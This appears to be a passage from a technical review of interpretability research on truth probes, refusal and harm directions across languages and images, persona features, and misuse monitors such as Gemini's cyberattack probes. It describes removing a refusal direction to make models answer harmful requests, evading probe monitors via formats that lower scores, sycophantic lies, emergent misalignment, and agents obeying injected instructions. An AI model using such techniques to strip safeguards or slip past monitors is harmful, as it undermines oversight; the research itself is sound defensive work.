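Suppose that an activation has two coordinates. The first shows whether the city in a statement is in the country the statement mentions, and the second shows whether the statement is true. The table gives invented activations for four statements and the scores from three probes. Each probe's direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, scaled to small whole numbers.

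| Statement | Activation | Probe trained on plain statements: (2, 1) | Probe trained on negated statements: (−2, 1) | Probe trained on both: (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (2, 1) | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−2, −1) | −5 | 3 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (−2, 1) | −3 | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (2, −1) | 3 | −5 | −1 |

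Each of the first two probes perfectly separates true from false on its own kind of statement and ranks the other kind exactly backwards, with an AUROC of 0. Their directions are 127° apart. The second coordinate still separates true from false in all four statements, so these results alone could wrongly suggest that the model represents truth in two unrelated ways. Neither probe isolated that coordinate because, in its training data, truth always varied together with whether the city and country matched.

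The same example shows that a probe can transfer perfectly without being a truth probe. A probe with the direction (1, 0) measures only whether the two places belong together. If that coordinate were the same in English and Chinese, the probe would transfer perfectly from plain English statements to plain Chinese ones.

Something like this happens in real models. Negation can reveal what a probe has learned, although it changes a sentence's truth rather than its format. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on plain statements at layers 4–10 of Llama 3.1 8B scored close to 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. They also found that, in early layers, more of the variation related to truth lay along a direction that reverses under negation than along one that doesn't. In later layers, the opposite was true. In the table, if the first coordinate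 shrank from 2 to 0.5, the probe trained on plain statements would have the direction (0.5, 1) and rank the negated statements correctly.

Larger and newer models seem better at separating the two. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B, but any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low bar. Mishra and colleagues' medical probes, trained on models of up to 8 billion parameters, still tended to reject correct answers that contained an explicit negation.

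### What else a lie detector may be reading

Truth goes together with many other properties in ordinary training data. von Klinski and colleagues built three tests that set it against one of them at a time:

- Likelihood: the prompt contains examples in which wrong answers earn points, which makes a wrong answer the more probable continuation.
- A character's belief: the model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
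- Obedience: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

Every earlier probe failed at least one test in Llama 3.3 70B. On the third test, all but one had an AUROC below 0.4, so they tended to rank obedient wrong answers above disobedient correct ones. The exception scored 0.956 on that test but 0 on the test of a character's belief.

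Changing the training data fixed much of this. The researchers took simple statements, plain and negated, and added questions for which the prompt told the model to give the wrong answer, so that the true answer was both unlikely and contrary to the prompt. The resulting probe scored 1.0 on all three tests. Those scores are less informative than its 0.976 when true and false answers appeared under the same character's prompt, because the researchers had designed the training data to break these very associations.

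Passing the three tests doesn't rule out other confounds. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three almost perfectly, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt. The probe must have been responding to some other property that usually accompanies truth.

### A different kind of truth or lie

Probe performance usually falls more when the task changes than when the wording does. When Mishra and colleagues tested their medical probe on questions from Indian entrance exams, AUROC fell by 0.21, more than twice the loss from changing style. It fell by 0.12 on a third set of medical questions. Rewriting 100 of the Indian questions in the style of the US ones made almost no difference (0.559 against 0.561), so the layout of the questions was not the cause. Moving to new medical specialties within the US questions lowered AUROC by only 0.03. By elimination,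 the researchers suspect that the drop on the Indian questions comes from how the Indian exam writers wrote the wrong answers.

Harder statements can have a similar effect. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country, then tested it on statements about five cities. It scored 0.57, while a new probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82.

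In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven sets of questions, including trivia, biology and mathematics, to predict whether a model's answers were correct. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The title overstates this a little, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60° and orthogonal directions are 90° apart. The directions for two sets of general-knowledge questions had a similarity above 0.7, and probes transferred well between those sets.

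A probe trained on six of the tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained only on the seventh. Even the best weighted combination of the six separate probe directions did worse than that specialised probe. But a single probe trained on all seven tasks did nearly as well as the specialised probes, and so did one made by adding the seven directions together.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile such results by proposing that a model has some directions that mark truth in every domain, some in several, and some in only one. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these, which may not work in other domains even if a general direction exists.

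They tested this in Llama 3.3 70B with true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The probes almost completely failed on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The first was sycophancy, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements and the researchers counted true ones as lies.

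A probe trained on this second kind of lie scored 0.28, below chance, on ordinary truths and falsehoods. This is partly explained by the dataset labeling true sentences as lies, so a probe that learned to detect factual truth from it would rate ordinary true statements as more likely to be lies than false ones.

One probe trained on every domain, however, performed about as well in each as the best specialised probe. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general truth directions exist. The result does show that one direction can separate true from false in all the tested domains, but that direction need not correspond to a general concept of truth. Suppose factual truths and falsehoods lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and honest and sycophantic answers at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on facts has the direction (1, 0) and gives every honest or sycophantic answer a score of 0. The direction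 (1, 1) perfectly separates truths from falsehoods and honest answers from sycophantic ones, even though it only adds two unrelated signals.

Azizian and colleagues' result fits this picture, since adding seven separate directions worked about as well as training on all seven sets at once. Ying and colleagues also suggest that their general directions may be combinations of narrower ones. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B, most narrow directions slightly increased its preference for correct over incorrect answers, while the general direction slightly reduced it.

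A combined direction is good enough for a monitor if the training data covers the kinds of lies the monitor will be used to detect. It may not be enough for lies that nobody anticipated, so leaving one domain out of training, as Azizian and colleagues did, is a stricter test than training on all of them.

Probes for different types of deception seem to detect some of the same signals. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for particular types of deception, and many different probes detected evasion, hoaxes and forgery well. But the matching probe was among the three best for its type in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about 3 if 16 probes were ranked at random.

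Further training can also change which lies a probe catches. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original Llama 70B model, but only 0.62 in the version trained as a chat assistant. A developer who builds a probe before this training would need to test it again afterwards.

### When a right angle is misleading

Several of these studies use the angle between two probes as evidence that a model represents truth differently. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine explained only 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred. A version that takes account of the data explained 98%:

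$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' directions, and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary in probe A's test data. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. If probe B, which was trained on the same kind of data, ranks the examples almost perfectly, any probe whose scores closely follow B's will also do well.

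The measure is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it, because it requires a probe already trained in the new domain. It also shows why an ordinary, unweighted angle can be misleading. The activations in this study had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can match along those directions and still look nearly orthogonal because they differ along thousands of others that hardly affect any score. Poulis and colleagues found near-right angles between truth directions under different instructions, and Opiełka and colleagues found them between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Neither study weighted its angles by the data, so the angles may exaggerate how much the instruction or prompt format changes the representation.

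## Harm, refusal and persona features across languages, images and code

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm and then decline to help. It might recognise harm equally well in Yoruba and English but refuse only in English. Its answers in Yoruba would then look the same as those of a model that never recognised the harm. The difference matters for monitoring, because a monitor that reads the model's activations could detect that the model recognised the harm even when it answers anyway.

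Most research on this question uses a refusal direction, which *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced. The refusal direction $r$ is a model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average activation on harmless ones, the same kind of difference that gives the simplest probe its direction. Adding $r$ to the activations while the model runs makes it refuse harmless requests. Removing $r$, by subtracting the part of every activation that lies along it, makes the model answer harmful ones.

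In English, however, chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so $r$ mixes the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured the two separately in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. The harm direction separated harmful requests from their harmless counterparts by about five standard deviations. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.16, an angle of about 81°. A model could therefore still recognize harm in a new format but not refuse.

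### Refusal directions in 14 languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages. They then built refusal directions from requests that the model tended to refuse. When they removed the English direction, models answered far more harmful requests in every language. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked about as well, and models answered around 90% or more of harmful requests in nearly all the languages. The directions for different languages were also roughly parallel. In Llama 3.1 8B, their similarity peaked around layer 12 of 32.

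This is good evidence of a shared direction, because intervening on the directions changed what the models did. But a shared direction evidently doesn't guarantee equal refusal across languages. Without any intervention, the same Llama model answered 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless requests less cleanly outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is high when activations for each kind of request lie close together and far from those for the other kind. In Llama, English scored 0.50, Yoruba 0.32 and German 0.22. Although German scored lower than Yoruba, the model answered only 3.5% of harmful German requests, so separation at the layer they measured can't fully explain refusal.

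### The same direction with a different threshold

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested whether models recognized harmful requests that they failed to refuse. They extended the same dataset to 23 languages, grouped by share of Common Crawl. Across three models, refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Amharic, Khmer and Yoruba. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they still distinguished between the two.

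The researchers built one direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. Its AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them, but harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages. Adding the direction restored many refusals, though it had to be added more strongly in these languages than in English or German.

The direction therefore carried over to other languages but the threshold did not, as in the offset example in the first section. The model's later layers seem to apply something like a fixed cut-off, and harmful requests in Amharic or Khmer often fall below it. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the target language were often enough to set a better cut-off for a classifier.

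Aziz and colleagues then used such a classifier to decide when to add the direction and when to remove it. With 32 examples of each kind, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in low-resource languages reached 54.5 points, compared with about 34 points without intervention. Adding the direction still didn't produce refusals for some harmful requests, so the cut-off doesn't explain every failure.

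A model may also give a harmless answer to a harmful request only because it misunderstood the request. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters could recover the goal of 99.2% of requests in English but only 10.0–48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Their rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% to 52.7%, but they did not refuse more often. On requests that the models understood, the rate stayed about the same. Studies that count only harmful answers can therefore make models look safer in these languages than they are.

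### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeats Wang and colleagues' experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows how many harmful requests Qwen2.5-14B answered after Ivanova removed a refusal direction taken from each language.

| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
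|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The high rates for Bashkir and Tajik leave little room for an increase. Ivanova corrects for this by calculating how much of the remaining room each intervention used:

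$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $c$ is the proportion of harmful requests that the model answers. Removing the English direction gave a $c$ of 0.81 for Bashkir and 0.89 for Tajik, so the few refusals in those languages depend on it. Adding the direction cut the answered requests to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, but to 1% in Belarusian.

Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any language, which is too strong for Tajik. The Tajik direction gave a $\Delta$ of 0.30 for English and 0.63 for Belarusian, a weaker effect than the English direction's but far from zero. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English, and removing it in Bashkir itself made the model answer fewer harmful requests.

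The method may be part of the problem, since a refusal direction is hard to estimate in a language where the model hardly ever refuses. The choice of layer also matters. At layer 30, where Ivanova took the English direction, the Bashkir direction was at right angles to it. The two were most similar at layers 35–40, while the Tajik and English directions were most similar at layers 20–25. A probe that reads only layer 30 could miss a signal at another layer. The translations are also in doubt, because no native speaker of the three languages checked them.

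The most pessimistic result comes from an August 2026 study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, calculated how much of the English refusal direction $r_{\text{en}}$ survives in the corresponding direction $r_\ell$ for another language:

$$\text{retained} = 100 \times \frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}} = 100 \times \cos\theta \times \frac{\lVert r_\ell\rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{en}}\rVert}$$

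This measure combines rotation, through the angle $\theta$, with attenuation, through the ratio of lengths, as the second form shows. For most combinations of model and language, it was below 10%, and it was sometimes negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. The cosine there was 0.46, which together with the 27% means that the Swahili direction was about 62° from the English one and 59% as long.

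A low figure doesn't by itself mean that an English probe would fail, because how well the probe ranks requests also depends on how much their scores vary. A negative figure is stronger evidence of failure, because it means that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones. Oppong and colleagues found this for Amharic in Llama. But Aziz and colleagues found good separation in every low-resource language they tested, including Amharic, and one of their models was Llama 3.1 8B.

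The choice of layer may explain some of this disagreement. Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where removing the direction most reduced refusal, which was layer 10 in Llama. Oppong and colleagues reported their main results at layer 16 for all models. They also used different requests and an English direction instead of one pooled from ten languages. Nobody has yet tested both directions on the same requests at the same layers.

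### Shared recognition and separate refusals

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) measured recognition of harm and refusal separately in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages. They measured recognition by comparing harmful requests with matched harmless ones, and refusal by comparing replies that refused with replies that complied.

At layer 11 of 19, the harm directions for English and five Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. The directions for the Indian languages were 59–67% as long as the English one, which suggests that the model represents harm more weakly in those languages but in nearly the same direction. The refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, and the change that accompanied a refusal was largest near the output.

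The harm direction still affected refusal. When Kompella and Mahajan added it at layer 10 for every word the model generated, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered in Indian languages, and 4% of the harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse only about 13% of the harmful requests. When they added the harm direction only once, its effect faded before it reached the output. Recognizing harm therefore seems to lead to refusal gradually, while the model writes its reply.

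In Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the many small networks, or experts, in a layer. Researchers listed the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely associated with harmful requests. The Jaccard overlap between the lists for English and the Indian languages was 0.43 at layer 11 but only 0.03, about chance, at the last layer. They suggest this may be why refusal fails in one language and not another. But the overlap would also be at chance if no expert in the last layer responded specifically to harm, because each list would then be arbitrary.

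In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), Upadhyaya and Sikdar found a similar division in three other models and eight languages. At each layer, they selected the five SAE features that best predicted a harmful reply from the model and the five that best predicted a harmless one. The strongest predictors were mostly in the last third of the network, whereas features were most similar across languages in the middle third.

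The features that languages share in the middle layers may be less relevant to safety than they seem. In Qwen and Gemma, the predictive signal peaked only in the late layers, so the shared middle-layer features predicted harmful replies less well. Overlap between lists of five features is also a coarse measure, since one shared feature gives 0.11 and two give 0.25.

Removing these features also sometimes made the model less fluent or changed the language of its reply, and in one experiment the reply switched languages completely. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that the safety features in Llama and Qwen pointed in similar directions to the features that mark language, especially in late layers. In Gemma, the two kinds were mostly separate.

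These results are compatible with the parallel directions that Wang and colleagues found. They calculated those directions by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, so the directions reflect recognition of harm as well as refusal. In Llama, the similarity between languages was highest before the middle of the network. The evidence for a shared representation of harm is stronger than the evidence for a shared way of producing a refusal.

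### The assistant persona in 31 languages

A chat model's default persona is the helpful assistant, and some attacks work by getting it to play another character. Yoo, Rozen and Harris measured the assistant persona in Qwen3-32B in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (November 2026). For each of 31 languages, they took the model's average activation when it answered as itself and subtracted its average activation when it was playing a role.

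The resulting persona directions had cosine similarities with the English one ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Directions for languages with a smaller share of the web were less similar to the English one and shorter.

Measurement noise explains little of the Swahili result. Two separate estimates of the Swahili direction had a similarity of 0.886, and two of the English direction had a similarity of 0.969. If the true Swahili and English directions were identical, their estimates should have a similarity of about $\sqrt{0.886 \times 0.969} = 0.93$.

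Differences in role-playing could explain more. The model fully adopted the requested role in 82% of its replies in high-resource languages but only 38% in low-resource ones. Yoo and colleagues' main analysis used only the replies that fully adopted the role, but they found the same trends when they included all the replies. A language model translated the prompts, and no person checked the translations.

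Earlier researchers had proposed a safeguard that raises any activation below a fixed threshold along the assistant direction. With the threshold set for English, the model's ordinary state was above it in English but below it in each of the other 30 languages, so the safeguard would alter normal replies in all those languages.

Yet the English direction remained useful for steering. Yoo and colleagues gave the model harmful requests in nine languages and told it to play a harmful character. Without steering, it gave clear and useful help 51.1% of the time. Steering it towards the assistant reduced this to 22.9%, and steering it away increased it to as much as 57.7%. When they steered away from the assistant, a language's own direction produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than the English one. A direction can therefore rotate considerably between languages and still be similar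 enough for steering to work.

### Harmful pictures and the wording of the question

In vision-language models, refusal depends heavily on the text that accompanies a picture. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, combining 472 harmful intents with eight image conditions and three kinds of question. When a harmful picture accompanied an unrelated, harmless question, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. When the question was harmful, changing the picture usually made little difference.

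Answering a harmless question beside a harmful picture is usually fine, so the figure of 26% isn't evidence of unsafe behaviour. Li and colleagues count refusals to answer such questions as mistakes. A better test is to ask the model to list the steps of the activity in the picture, so that the harm comes only from the image.

| Model | Harmless question, harmful picture | Request for steps, harmful picture | Request for steps, harmful text shown as an image |
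|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.5% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 17.4% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.5% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 3.5% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

These refusal rates show that a picture can trigger refusal, and in some models it usually does. Words inside an image trigger refusal more reliably, probably because the model reads them and treats them like other text.

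To find the neurons responsible for refusal, Li and colleagues used probes to select neurons whose activity differed between harmful requests the model refused and safe ones it answered. They then replaced each neuron's activity with its average on safe requests and checked whether refusal became less likely. Because other neurons can compensate when one stops contributing, they repeated the search twice after disabling the neurons already found.

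The search on text found 48–130 neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total, while the same search on pictures found 0–9. Disabling the text neurons lowered refusal by an average of 43 points for harmful questions and by 20 points when the harm came only from a picture. Disabling the visual neurons had no consistent effect on new pictures. Refusing pictures and refusing text therefore depend partly on the same components (the fifth sense of "the same"). In some models, though, disabling the text neurons mainly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot" and left more of the decision to refuse intact.

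Li and colleagues also conclude that safety in response to pictures is spread over at least 50 directions, compared with about five for text. Their results for Qwen2.5-VL don't support this contrast well. The table shows how much refusal of harmful pictures fell when they removed the directions that best separated harmful from safe pictures, with random directions as a control.

| Directions removed | Fall in refusal | Fall with random directions | Difference |
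|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 5 points | 25 points |
| 5 | 33 points | 11 points | 22 points |
| 10 | 40 points | 13 points | 27 points |
| 50 | 53 points | 25 points | 28 points |
| 100 | 43 points | 16 points | 27 points |

After subtracting the control, removing one direction had nearly as much effect as removing 50. For text, removing up to 100 directions never lowered refusal by more than 5 points beyond the control, so that test is little help in judging how concentrated the text signal is. A single direction may still account for much of the refusal of pictures, even if no small group of neurons does.

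### Text directions that work on pictures

If pictures and text share such a direction, a refusal direction built from text alone should affect how a model treats unsafe pictures. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) tested this in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* by having five models caption safe and unsafe images.

At first, steering also made the models refuse many safe pictures. In Gemma 3, the activations for pictures had a large component along the refusal direction whatever the pictures showed, so safe and harmful pictures both scored high on it. In the geometric model from the first section, the format part $m_f$ pointed towards refusal.

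D'Incà and colleagues subtracted the average activation for randomly coloured images to remove this offset. Such images show nothing safe or unsafe, so subtracting their average should not also remove the concept. The activations for unsafe pictures then moved towards those for refused texts, and the activations for safe pictures moved towards those for accepted texts. The researchers strengthened the refusal direction only when a picture's corrected score was positive.

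| Model | Unsafe pictures refused, before and after | Safe pictures refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% |

The method required no unsafe pictures for training. Without the correction for the offset, Molmo2 refused 97.1% of unsafe pictures but also 99.2% of safe ones. The method also increased refusal of unsafe videos, for example from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL.

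A safeguard that wrongly refuses few safe pictures can still make a model much less accurate on other safe inputs. Qwen3.5 wrongly refused only 0.6% of safe pictures, the lowest rate of the five models, but its accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. The other four models' accuracy hardly changed.

### Why a shared mechanism can fail to respond

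The two sets of findings about pictures are consistent with each other if the models have a shared refusal mechanism that pictures often fail to trigger. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*. In a pilot test, a model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the text expressed the harm, but to only 53.3% when the harm depended on the picture.

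The researchers inspected 200 failures of Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37% of them, the reply showed no sign that the model had noticed the risky object. In the other 63%, the model engaged with the object but missed the danger. For example, it identified a gun in a picture and gave general advice about swapping its parts. Even these failures don't prove that the model had recognised the harm, because it could identify a gun without recognising that the request was harmful.

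To isolate the effect of wording, Xiao and colleagues paired the same unsafe picture and intent with either an explicitly harmful question or a harmless-sounding one. The two versions were close together on an axis for meaning but far apart on an axis for refusal. The researchers then took the average activation for harmful texts that the model had refused and subtracted the average for risky picture requests that it had answered. Adding this difference made the model more likely to refuse the picture requests. At certain layers, it had a much smaller effect on harmless requests.

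They also found that harmful words received 16.2% of the attention paid to text tokens, while the corresponding parts of a picture received 3.0% of the attention paid to image tokens. These shares aren't directly comparable, because a picture usually has many more tokens and most of them may show the background.

The failure resembles the one that Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages, where the direction was present but the signal was often too weak to trigger refusal. But a fixed cut-off can't fully explain how models treat pictures. The offset in Gemma 3 pushed even safe pictures towards refusal, yet the model refused only 0.1% of them before steering. Its later layers must use other information, perhaps including the format itself, to determine whether the model refuses.

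### From insecure code to answers in prose

Harmful effects of training can carry over from code to prose. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied insecure code without warning. The new model also gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions in prose, about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change.

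Format still mattered, since the model gave more misaligned answers when the prompt asked for them in a template resembling code. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on lists of numbers with sinister associations, and it gave misaligned answers only when the format of the question resembled the training data. A test in ordinary prose could therefore underestimate the misalignment or miss it. Safety training may likewise fail to cover harmful requests in unusual encodings.

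OpenAI researchers offered an explanation later in 2025, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used an SAE to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after this kind of training. One feature that became more active also fired on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made such answers less frequent.

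On this account, training on insecure code strengthens a persona that the model already represents, and the same persona then affects the model's prose. This is causal evidence of a feature that works in both formats. The feature may not be equally active in both, and the stronger effect in code-like templates suggests that format helps determine when the persona controls the output.

Yoo and colleagues (2026) suggested that a similar process could make a persona differ between languages. Chinese has one of the largest shares of the web among their 31 languages, but its assistant direction had a similarity of only 0.62 with the English one and was the longest of all. Qwen models refuse to answer or give false answers on some politically sensitive topics in Chinese, even when they have learned the facts. Training for this narrow behaviour might have shifted the model's wider persona in Chinese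 towards following rules. Yoo and colleagues could not test this explanation because they had no access to the training data.

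## Monitors in use and what format-dependence costs them

Refusal and persona directions often carried over to another language even when the scores along them shifted. A monitor compares scores with a threshold, so such a shift can make it miss most of the cases it would otherwise detect. Suppose a probe gives harmless English requests an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless requests and 75% of harmful ones. The table shows what happens if requests arrive in a second format and the threshold stays the same.

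| Effect of the second format | AUROC | False alarms | Harmful requests caught | Caught with a new threshold set for 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1% | 75% | 75% |
| Lowers every score by 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% | 75% |
| Raises every score by 1 | 0.98 | 9% | 95% | 75% |
| Halves the average harmful score | 0.86 | 1% | 20% | 20% |

Lowering every score by 1 halves the catch rate, to 37%, without changing AUROC. The operators would probably not notice, because they would see fewer false alarms.

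Halving the average harmful score does more damage, and a new threshold can't repair it. The harmless scores haven't changed, so a threshold of 2.33 still gives 1% false alarms. To catch 75% of harmful requests again, the operators would have to accept false alarms on about 20% of harmless ones.

Averages over formats hide these failures. If 5% of the harmful requests in a test are in the format that lowers every score, the overall catch rate falls only from 75% to 73%. But someone who wants to evade the monitor can send every request in that format. Developers need to measure recall, the share of harmful cases caught, separately for each format at the deployed threshold.

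### Thresholds that fail while the ranking holds

A probe's threshold can stop working after a model update even when the probe still separates harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as before. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts, then kept the probes and their thresholds fixed while replacing the model with a newer version. Updating Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2 cut the share of harmful prompts caught from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC, which measures separation across all thresholds, fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Another update raised the false alarm rate from 1.0% to 15.1% and changed AUROC by less than 0.006.

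An offset accounted for much, but not all, of the damage. In a second group of updates, the changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores together predicted the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of comparisons, compared with 73% for the change in the average alone. Three of the updates also changed the format by altering the text that the chat template places around a prompt, but the experiment can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the new weights.

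A threshold can also fail on new tasks, even when the probe's AUROC is high. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested whether probes could predict that an AI agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 positive cases. Part of the mismatch arises because the AUROC compares single attempts, while each case groups up to ten attempts at one task.

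For languages, some of the best-controlled evidence comes from output probabilities rather than activations. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial classifiers. A system acted on an answer only if its probability was at least 0.9, and otherwise passed the request to a person. One model correctly recognised "hey siri what's the time" in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30.

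Among requests that a classifier got right in both English and another language, the English version cleared the threshold 8.6–11.7 percentage points more often on average. With a separate threshold for each language, set to target a 5% error rate among automatic decisions, English still led by 17.3–18.9 points in the share of all requests handled automatically. Lower accuracy in the other languages explains part of that lead, but if the scores had differed only by a constant offset, the separate thresholds would have removed the lead.

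In this system, a probability that is too low only creates extra work for a person, but a misuse monitor that scores a harmful request too low lets it through.

### From short prompts to long ones in Gemini

A monitor can also fail when the format of the harmful request stays the same, as Google DeepMind found with its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts only. In the long test prompts, a harmful request came before, after or among entire codebases. The matching harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

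| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks rewritten as narratives missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Sliding-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
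| Probe found by automated search | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 27.6% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The linear probe fails because it averages across tokens. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes one nine-thousandth of the average, so its signal almost vanishes. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the many other tokens can still dilute the signal.

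Kramár and colleagues tried four remedies, and changing how the probe combines tokens worked best. Their chosen design takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This cut the share of long attacks missed to 3.0%. Using only the highest-scoring individual tokens caught every long attack but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, because a longer prompt is more likely to contain a high score by chance.

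They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and closed roughly half the gap in test error between the attention probe and the best possible one.

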